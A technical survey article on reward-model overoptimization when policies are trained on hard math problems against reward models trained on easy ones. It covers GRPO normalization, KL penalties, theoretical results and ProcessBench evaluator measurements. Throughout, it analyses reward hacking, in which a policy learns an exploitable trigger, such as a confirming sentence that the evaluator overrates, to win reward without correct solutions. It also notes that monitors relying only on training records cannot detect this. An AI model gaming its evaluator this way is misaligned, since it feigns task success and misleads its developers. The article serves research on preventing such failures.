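# Overoptimization when policies are trained on hard problems against reward models trained on easy ones

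## The training set-up and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it attempt problems, scoring the attempts, and making outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For school mathematics, a program can score an attempt by comparing the final answer with an answer key. For specialised work there may be no key, and expert graders make mistakes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), an early case for learning from easy examples, cites error rates as high as 40% among physics PhD students and graduates on narrow questions in their field.

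One response is to collect labels only on easy problems, where people can give them reliably. Developers train a scoring model on these labels, then use its scores to train a language model on hard problems. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this on competition mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. The scoring model may make mistakes on hard problems, and training would then reward the language model for triggering them.

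### The pipeline

Solutions to easy problems are first labelled right or wrong, either as a whole or line by line, by people or by comparison with an answer key. Developers then train a reward model on these labels. A reward model reads a problem and a solution and returns a number, and is usually a language model with a modified output. One whose labelled examples all come from easy problems is an easy-trained reward model. "Evaluator" is a broader term that also covers answer-checking programs and general language models prompted to act as judges.

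The policy is the language model being trained. It receives hard problems and writes several attempts at each. The reward model scores every attempt, and an update rule shifts the policy's probabilities towards the attempts with higher scores. The updated policy then tries a new batch of problems, and the loop repeats, often for hundreds of rounds. The loop never uses the correct answers to the hard problems. In the simplest version, the reward model stays fixed throughout.

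In experiments, researchers simulate the lack of labels by choosing hard problems whose answers they have and keeping those answers out of training. Afterwards, they use the answers to check whether the policy improved.

### How a reward model scores a solution

An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution is correct, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), the OpenAI study that made the comparison prominent, shows its labelling screen with a small algebra problem. The problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator.

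The table shows a correct solution next to one with a mistake in the fourth line, where the writer forgets to double the 7. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Step | Correct solution | PRM score | Solution with a slip | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | 0.98 | the same | 0.98 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.97 | the same | 0.97 |
| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.96 | the same | 0.96 |
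| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.15 |
| 5 | x = 14 | 0.94 | x = 7 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | | 0.94 | | 0.15 |
| Product | | 0.81 | | 0.12 |
| Last step | | 0.94 | | 0.90 |

An ORM would return a single number for each column, perhaps 0.9 and 0.2. To train one, Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They used the model's prediction at the end of the text as the score. The ORM has no answer key when it scores a solution to a new problem, so it estimates correctness from the text alone.

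A PRM needs marks on individual steps, which cost more. Lightman and colleagues paid people for 800,000 of them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), describes a cheaper method, which is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. This replaces the human marker but still requires a known answer, so it can't be used on problems without one either.

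Training usually needs one number per solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is treated as the probability that its step is correct given the ones before. When the step scores are 0 or 1, one wrong step makes the product zero, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. Taking only the last score assumes that it reflects all the earlier steps. That assumption fails in the table, because the PRM gives x = 7 a high score for following from the faulty line above it.

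Whether this happens in practice depends on the labels. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, label a step 1 only if that step and all earlier ones are correct, which would push the score of line 5 down. Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error, so their PRM had no examples of steps after an error. Sun and colleagues compared seven ways of combining scores and found that using only the last step's score worked poorly with human step labels but much better with labels from automatic completions.

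The choice also affects which habits are rewarded. Twenty correct steps scored at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36, well below the five-step solution in the table, so a product favours solutions with fewer steps. A last-step score barely penalises an early mistake. These biases are small when ranking a fixed set of solutions, but a policy in training can shift towards the solutions they favour.

### How scores change the policy

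A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Policy-gradient training adjusts those probabilities. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an attempt at a problem, and the attempt receives a score. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, the score expected on that problem, to get the advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in the attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with larger advantages producing larger changes.

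Algorithms differ mostly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares attempts at the same problem with one another. For a group of attempts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

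that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The DeepSeekMath run used groups of 64. With a PRM, the same paper standardizes the step scores and gives each token the sum of the standardized scores for the steps that end at or after it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give a wrong attempt as large an advantage as a correct one. Suppose three wrong attempts at a problem score 0.1 and a correct one scores 0.9. The mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.35, and the correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73. Suppose also that all four attempts at a harder problem are wrong, with scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.31. The mean is 0.16, the standard deviation is about 0.087, and the attempt at 0.31 also gets an advantage of 1.73. The reward model correctly gave that attempt a low score, but the update reinforces it as strongly as the correct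 solution. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions whose attempts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong have a small standard deviation, which inflates their advantages.

When every attempt at a problem fails, a plain answer check gives them all zero reward, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. *POPE* (2026), a study of exploration on hard problems, found that training on a hard problem alone often yields zero reward at first. A reward model, by contrast, almost always gives the attempts different scores. This is much of its appeal on hard problems, but the differences are useful only if they track quality.

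### Proxy reward, true accuracy and overoptimization

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. True accuracy is the share of solutions that are correct according to a trusted answer key, which training never uses. Overoptimization occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true accuracy stays flat or falls. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term in this broad sense, with human judgement of quality in place of an answer key. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reserves it for cases where more proxy reward lowers true reward. The broad sense suits easy-to-hard training better, because a run that uses weeks of computing without improving accuracy has also failed.

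Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of a course on these methods, does improve at the proxy, even on held-out prompts. Lambert therefore calls overoptimization a measurement problem, not a generalization problem. The distinction is less clear for a reward model trained on easy problems, because its measurements may be bad precisely where it has failed to generalize.

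The evaluator can make two kinds of mistake: a false positive is a wrong solution that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct solution that it rejects. With continuous scores, "accepts" means that it scores the solution above some threshold or, under GRPO, clearly above the rest of the group. Some false positives are accidents that the policy could not reliably repeat. A false positive is exploitable if the evaluator accepts the wrong solution because of a feature the policy can learn to produce. For example, if correct solutions to easy problems tended to end with a sentence confirming the answer, a reward model might learn to score solutions higher for including that sentence, which any wrong solution can do. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" differently, to mean a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. An answer key counts such a solution as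 correct, so true accuracy as defined above does not capture the faulty reasoning.

The last quantity is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For a given problem one samples outputs y from the trained policy π, compares the probability of each with its probability under the starting model π₀, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

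KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over y from π of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model is zero when the two behave identically. It would be 1 if every output of the trained policy were about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the divergence rises steadily over a reinforcement learning run, so it is a convenient measure of how much a policy has been optimized. With a KL penalty, the policy is trained to maximize its reward minus β times the divergence, and a larger β keeps it closer to the starting model.

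### What "hard" means

A problem can be hard in three senses. It can be hard for people, as judged by school grade, expert rating or competition level. It can be hard for the policy, as shown by a low pass rate (the share of the policy's attempts that are correct). Or its solution can be hard to check. Competition problems with numerical answers are often hard to solve but trivial to check against a key, whereas a long proof may take an expert days to verify.

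Human and model-based measures of difficulty agree at best moderately. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models on six question sets to estimate each question's difficulty. It did this with item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized tests, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. The paper compared the resulting ranking with human measures of difficulty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best match was 0.56, for answer length in the MATH collection of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps reached 0.49 on a set of grade-school word problems and −0.08 on MATH. *RIDE* (2025), using only 35 models, found a correlation of 0.34 between human-rated and model-based difficulty for mathematics questions.

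Difficulty for people and difficulty for the policy affect different parts of the pipeline. Reliable labels depend on people being able to solve or check the problems. The policy's pass rate determines the mix of correct and incorrect attempts that the reward model must score, and when it is low, nearly all attempts are wrong. A study that splits its problems by human difficulty level may class as easy many problems that the policy usually fails. The reward model then trains on more of these problems than the term "easy-trained" suggests.

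### Why easy labels might be enough

The method assumes that judging a solution is easier than producing one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly made this assumption for "many tasks we want to solve". They noted that judging a bare yes-or-no answer takes as much work as answering the question, but argued that judging is easier when the answer comes with an explanation. This is one reason to score written-out solutions.

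Even where the assumption holds, it only compares solving and judging on the same problem. Easy-to-hard training also needs the skill of judging to carry over from easy problems to hard ones. It may carry over because long solutions consist of short steps, and a dropped factor of 2 looks much the same in a hard problem as in an easy one. But solutions to hard problems can also contain errors that are rare in easy ones, such as a theorem applied outside its conditions or a case left out of a long argument. Kordi and colleagues found that models trained on one band of difficulty did best on neighbouring bands and worse as the gap widened, at times worse than with no training at all. This gives some reason for caution, although they trained models to answer questions, and an evaluator may transfer better than a solver.

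### Two shifts away from the labelled data

A reward model is most reliable on data similar to its training data, and easy-to-hard training departs from that data in two ways. The problems are harder, and the solutions come from a policy that has been changing to score higher on the reward model. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar distinction for PRMs, between unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps, though their unfamiliar steps come from other language models that write solutions differently. Those differences have no particular connection to the reward model's errors. An optimized policy is a worse case because training selects outputs for their high scores, which favors outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

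The shift in problems is fixed once developers choose the training set, but the shift in solutions grows with every update. Ackermann and colleagues show that, unless the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits later outputs, even with unlimited labels of the original kind. The DeepSeekMath team also expected an old reward model to become inadequate as training went on, and tried retraining it on the policy's newer outputs.

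The reward model learns from labeled solutions to easy problems, written by an unoptimized model, but during policy training it scores solutions to hard problems, written by an optimized one. Researchers can study the change in difficulty alone by scoring a fixed set of solutions to hard problems, or the effect of optimization alone by training a policy on easy problems. A reward model that ranks the fixed set well may still fail during policy training, since the set may include none of the wrong solutions that the policy will later find.

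## What theory says about errors on hard problems

The damage from wrong solutions with high scores depends on how often the policy produces them and whether it can learn to produce more of them.

### What the training objective favours

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the KL-penalized objective, reward minus β times the divergence, as the standard one for training against a learned model of human preferences. For a single problem, the best possible policy has a simple form:

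π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing solution y, r(y) is the solution's score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rewriting r(y) in terms of π\* turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*) for any policy π. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same form for a single update step, with the step size in place of 1/β.

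This formula has no term for correctness. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's attempts at a hard problem are correct and score 0.9. Another 1% are wrong but contain something the reward model overrates, so they score 1.0. The other 97% are wrong and score 0.2. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the penalty weakens, given these invented scores and starting percentages.

| β | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Correct | Overrated and wrong |
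|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0.22 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.61 | 30.4% | 25.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.47 | 0.94 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| 0.05 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| 0.02 | 4.53 | 1.00 | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Accuracy rises twentyfold and then collapses, while proxy reward rises throughout. Mild optimization improves accuracy because the reward model can tell the two high-scoring groups from the bulk of bad attempts. Accuracy collapses under strong optimization because the policy is then pushed toward one high-scoring group over the other, and the reward model ranks those two groups in the wrong order.

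A KL penalty also doesn't distinguish mistakes from successes. Suppose a set of solutions has probability a under the starting model. Moving all of the policy's probability onto that set, without changing the proportions inside it, produces a KL divergence of log(1/a) from the starting model. For the correct solutions to a problem with a 60% pass rate, the divergence is 0.5. At a 2% pass rate it is 3.9, but if 5% of the starting attempts share some overrated feature, moving all the probability onto those attempts produces a divergence of only 3.0. On a hard problem, the exploit may therefore be closer to the starting policy than the right answer is. Wahi (2026) argues more generally in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the starting policy cannot rank methods by their vulnerability, because a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that was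 already nearby.

### The measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers, and then optimized against the smaller models. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting true reward to zero at the start, they fitted these curves:

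Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the penalty weight above. Setting each curve's derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 2.7 times its own. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

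Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, and β shrank smoothly as they made the reward models larger. If that attribution is right, a reward model trained on easy problems should have a larger β and an earlier peak on hard ones. That is a reasonable guess, but these experiments did not test it, because the reward models learned preferences about general instructions, all the prompts came from one distribution, and difficulty was not a variable.

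Later work supports the overall shape of the reinforcement learning curve more than its exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a ceiling on the gain from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. With M preference comparisons and a divergence budget K, the gain in true reward is at most

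σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise the ceiling. Data helps slowly: ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful budget. The quantity p also stands, loosely, for how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others. Cutting it by a factor of 100 takes about 4.6 off the useful budget. This is as near as the model comes to a difficulty shift, and it isn't very near, since p is the same for every prompt.

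### Why most accepted solutions to a hard problem can be wrong

The solutions an evaluator accepts are less likely to be correct on hard problems, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The table shows what it would accept out of 1,000 attempts, and includes a case in which it becomes more lenient on hard problems.

| Pass rate | Wrong solutions accepted | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Correct share of accepted |
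|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 570 | 20 | 97% |
| 2% | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2% | 20% | 19 | 196 | 9% |

The fall from 97% to 28% happens because hard problems produce far more wrong attempts, not because the evaluator gets worse. With so many wrong attempts, even a small false acceptance rate produces more false positives than there are correct solutions. An evaluator can therefore have excellent accuracy on easy problems even though most of its approvals on hard problems are mistakes.

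Even in the worst case in the table, however, 9% of accepted attempts are correct, compared with 2% of all attempts. If training makes accepted solutions more likely without favouring any particular kind of mistake, accuracy should go up.

### Random errors slow learning down

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, set out the algebra. Assume that the evaluator's errors depend only on whether a solution is correct, and not on anything else about it. A correct solution then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

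J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes whatever correct and wrong solutions have in common, leaving the ideal signal multiplied by J. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often. For a reward model with continuous scores, the corresponding quantity is the average score of correct solutions minus the average score of wrong ones.

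In the example, J is 0.90 when the evaluator accepts 5% of wrong solutions and 0.75 when it accepts 20%. In the second case, with a 2% pass rate, the evaluator accepts 21.5% of all attempts, and the standard deviation of the reward is 0.41. Under GRPO with large groups, correct attempts then have an average advantage of 1.79, and wrong attempts have an average of −0.04. A fifth of the wrong attempts get a large positive advantage, but the negative advantages of the other four-fifths together slightly outweigh it. With these purely random errors, correct attempts would still have a slightly higher average advantage than wrong ones even if the evaluator accepted 94% of wrong solutions.

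Rad and colleagues work out what this means over a whole GRPO run. In their simplest model, the share p of wrong attempts at a problem changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is negative, p rises towards one, and if J is zero, there is no systematic change. Noise affects how long training takes but not where it ends, so an evaluator with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Rad and colleagues found the predicted switch at J = 0 when they flipped rewards at random in training on Python problems.

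This is the most encouraging theoretical result for easy-to-hard training, but it has limits. Learning is very slow when nearly all attempts are wrong. With the evaluator that accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the formula predicts progress about 80 times slower at a 2% pass rate than at 50%, and raising false acceptance to 20% halves the speed again. At a pass rate of exactly zero, the policy never learns the problem. A KL penalty changes the endpoint as well as the speed. Gupta and Joshi point out that training then settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and longer training need not close the gap.

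The relevant J is the one measured on the hard problems. An evaluator might have J = 0.9 on easy problems and J = −0.1 on hard ones, and training on the hard ones would then make the policy worse at them. Developers who knew both error rates could correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that such a correction recovers the error-free gradient exactly for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, and approximately for GRPO itself. However, estimating those rates on hard problems requires correct answers to them, which easy-to-hard training assumes are unavailable.

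### Errors with a trigger

J is based on the assumption that every wrong solution is equally likely to be accepted. Learned evaluators are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, because their mistakes depend on features of the text.

The earlier evaluator that accepts 5% of wrong solutions might instead accept exactly those that end with a sentence confirming the answer. If 5% of the starting policy's wrong solutions end that way, all the error rates before training match those of the random case, and J is still 0.90. But a wrong solution with the confirming sentence is always accepted, while a correct solution is accepted only 95% of the time, so the policy gains more by adding the sentence than by solving the problem.

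As more wrong solutions include the sentence, the false-positive rate rises, even though the evaluator has not changed. When half of the wrong solutions contain it, the rate is 50% and J is 0.45. When all of them do, J is −0.05. J depends on both the evaluator and the current policy, and according to Rad and colleagues, it determines only the direction of learning at each moment. If adding the sentence also guarantees acceptance for correct solutions, the situation improves only a little, because correct and wrong solutions then earn the same reward and training no longer favors correct ones.

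GRPO's normalization strongly reinforces the exploit early on. If the evaluator accepts one attempt in a group of eight, the rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The accepted attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.65, and each of the others has −0.38. On an easier problem, where the evaluator accepts five of the eight attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of only 0.77. In general, a lone accepted attempt in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1), or about 7.9 for the groups of 64 in the DeepSeekMath run.

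On hard problems, the evaluator often accepts exactly one attempt in a group. When the pass rate is 2% and the evaluator accepts 5% of wrong solutions, this happens in about a third of groups, and 72% of those accepted attempts are wrong. If the evaluator accepts 20% of wrong solutions, the share of groups with exactly one accepted attempt is about the same, but 91% of those attempts are wrong.

These pushes mostly cancel when errors are random, because the evaluator accepts wrong solutions that differ widely and rejects most attempts resembling any of them. With a trigger, every false acceptance reinforces the same behavior. The exploit in the example also starts out more common than correct solutions, since about 5% of attempts contain the confirming sentence and only 2% are correct. A group of eight attempts has a 33% chance of including the exploit and a 15% chance of including a correct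 solution.

Rad and colleagues prove that when several ways of solving a problem all earn full reward, GRPO drives the policy towards whichever was most common at the start. Their proof concerns correct solutions, but the mathematics depends only on the rewards, which suggests that the result also applies to an exploit that always earns full reward. On a hard problem, such an exploit could easily be more common at the start than the correct solution, and GRPO would then drive the policy towards the exploit.

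Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse exploitable errors directly. They consider an evaluator that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They show that q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The vectors s_H, s_G and s_N are the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of accepted wrong responses (false positives), correct responses and rejected responses, respectively. The term containing q is never negative and grows with q, so false positives become self-reinforcing as they become common. The other term measures a side effect, and is positive if the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false positives over correct responses. That could happen if, for example, correct responses use long,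 tidy working and false positives use even more of it. This term can also be negative, in which case it may outweigh the term containing q and make q shrink.

Accuracy can improve even as q grows, if total acceptance rises fast enough that the policy produces more correct solutions while they make up a smaller share of what the evaluator accepts. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the starting value of q. Accuracy improved when q started at 0.1, improved and then declined when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5. These thresholds are specific to a toy problem, but the base-rate example shows that q starts higher on harder problems, at 0.72 with a 2% pass rate compared with 0.03 with a 60% pass rate.

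The same paper proves that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. With the same evaluator, training would produce identical responses, scores and gradients whether all accepted responses were correct or some were wrong, so no monitor that relies only on these can distinguish the two cases. Nor can any adjustment based on them guarantee fewer accepted mistakes without losing correct responses. This is a worst-case result, covering every pattern of correctness consistent with the evaluator's verdicts. Easy-to-hard training also has labels on easy problems, but these help determine which solutions to hard problems are correct only if one assumes that what makes a solution correct carries over. Researchers who know the true answers can track the gap between the evaluator's verdicts and actual correctness directly, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does with deliberately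 degraded evaluators.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a strong KL penalty can contain these errors depends on how the largest errors are distributed. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

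Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, with a finite mean. Then some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. We can raise the average reward by about c by choosing a large threshold t and adjusting the policy so that outputs scoring above t appear with probability c/t. The resulting divergence is about c/t times log(1/P), where P is the original probability of those outputs. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average, even when the proxy reward is very high. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

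Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, then the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens. They give a counterexample to show that the result can fail without independence. In it, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model errs only on outputs whose true value lies between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero, but they are large. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores therefore favours mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and the average true value goes back to zero.

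Solutions to mathematics problems do not meet the conditions of either theorem. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But the favourable theorem assumes that the true value has no upper limit, and correctness is either 0 or 1. It also assumes that the reward model's error is independent of the true value, which fails because a model whose scores stop at 1 can overrate only wrong solutions. In the table at the start of the section, accuracy collapses despite bounded scores and a KL penalty.

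Heavy tails may not be the main worry for preference reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on true value.

### What low test error can guarantee

Testing the reward model before using it is a limited safeguard, because a low average error can hide large errors on rare solutions. An average error of 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, could mean that the model scores 999 of every 1,000 test solutions correctly and the other one completely wrong. If that solution has a feature that the policy can learn to produce, optimization can make solutions with that feature the usual output.

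Fluri and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. They measure failure by regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available policy. If the test distribution covers every possible behaviour, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. The more thinly the test data cover the rarest behaviours, the lower that error must be, and for any fixed error above zero, some test distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises moving away from the starting policy. These worst-case results show what a given test error fails to rule out, but not much about how a typical reward model will behave.

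*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a result in which coverage also matters. When reward models are linear in their features, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant behaviour. Gupta and Joshi cite older theory in which a few states with corrupted rewards are enough to cause nearly the worst possible regret.

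Any such condition is hard to meet in easy-to-hard training, because a reward model's average error on a test set of easy problems places no limit on its errors on hard ones. Guarantees of this kind would need a further assumption about how the reward model's accuracy changes with difficulty, and whether that assumption holds is an empirical question.

### The case without a theory

Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative updates. Rad and colleagues analyse GRPO, but they assume that reward errors are random among correct solutions and among wrong ones. Moya and colleagues allow exploitable errors, but their policy follows the exact gradient of expected reward, without groups or division by a standard deviation. They also assume a fixed evaluator that never rejects a correct response, whereas reward models on hard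 problems both reject correct responses and accept wrong ones.

Combining the two analyses would require tracking how a rare trigger becomes more common when normalization magnifies each lone acceptance. It would also require accounting for batches of many problems. A policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so a trigger learned on problems it cannot solve may spread to problems it can, while correct rewards on the easier problems discourage the trigger. No published result gives the pass rate, or the mix of easy and hard problems, at which one effect outweighs the other.

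## Tests of evaluators on fixed solutions to harder problems

Testing an evaluator on fixed solutions shows how its errors change with problem difficulty, before any policy is trained against it. Researchers collect solutions to problems at several difficulty levels, determine which are correct, and compare the evaluator's verdicts with those labels.

### Finding the first wrong step

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,400 solutions and asked evaluators to name the first wrong step in each, or report that there was none. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level problems). Twelve open-weight language models wrote the solutions, and annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics located the errors.

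The annotators' experience supports the premise that people label hard problems less reliably. They hesitated over olympiad solutions when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Even with these, the first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the wrong Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, compared with 67% for GSM8K. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because annotators could not agree.

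An evaluator gets credit for a wrong solution only if it identifies the right step. Its overall score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on wrong and correct solutions, so an evaluator that accepts everything scores zero. A PRM identifies the first step whose score falls below a threshold. For PRMs with continuous scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold on GSM8K and kept it for the harder sets, as a developer with only easy labels would have to.

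The table gives F1 scores. Those for the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, which came out later, are from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| PRM800K-trained PRM, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
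| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The PRM800K-trained model is the clearest example of an evaluator trained on easier problems. Zheng and colleagues trained it on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected for MATH problems, leaving out any problem in the test. The model's score drops by 12 points from MATH to OlympiadBench and by 18 from MATH to Omni-MATH. Skywork's score drops by more than 30 points on both. A badly placed threshold explains little of that drop, since Skywork's scores rise only to 27.1 and 23.1 with the best threshold for each set.

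Narrow training data can't be the whole explanation, because prompted general-purpose models also do worse on harder problems. Separating the effect of training data from that of difficulty would require training the same PRM with and without labels on olympiad problems, which Zheng and colleagues did not do. Better PRMs have raised scores at every level, but the 72B model still scores 16 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. It also had large-scale step supervision, which *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) credits for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's lead over the method that paper proposes. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), however, reports that a PRM trained without such labels found more errors than a prompted judge, with the largest gains on OlympiadBench (13 points) and Omni-MATH (15 points).

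Hard problems also make step labels from automatic completions less reliable. Among solutions with a correct final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A completion can therefore reach the right answer from a faulty step, which is then labeled as good.

### Missed errors and rejected solutions

F1 combines two kinds of error that have different effects on training. The next table separates them for three of the evaluators.

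| Evaluator | Error | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K-trained PRM | first wrong step missed | 47% | 52% | 64% | 70% |
| | correct solution rejected | 5% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | first wrong step missed | 38% | 56% | 82% | 86% |
| | correct solution rejected | 17% | 31% | 68% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | first wrong step missed | 30% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
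| | correct solution rejected | 9% | 23% | 42% | 34% |

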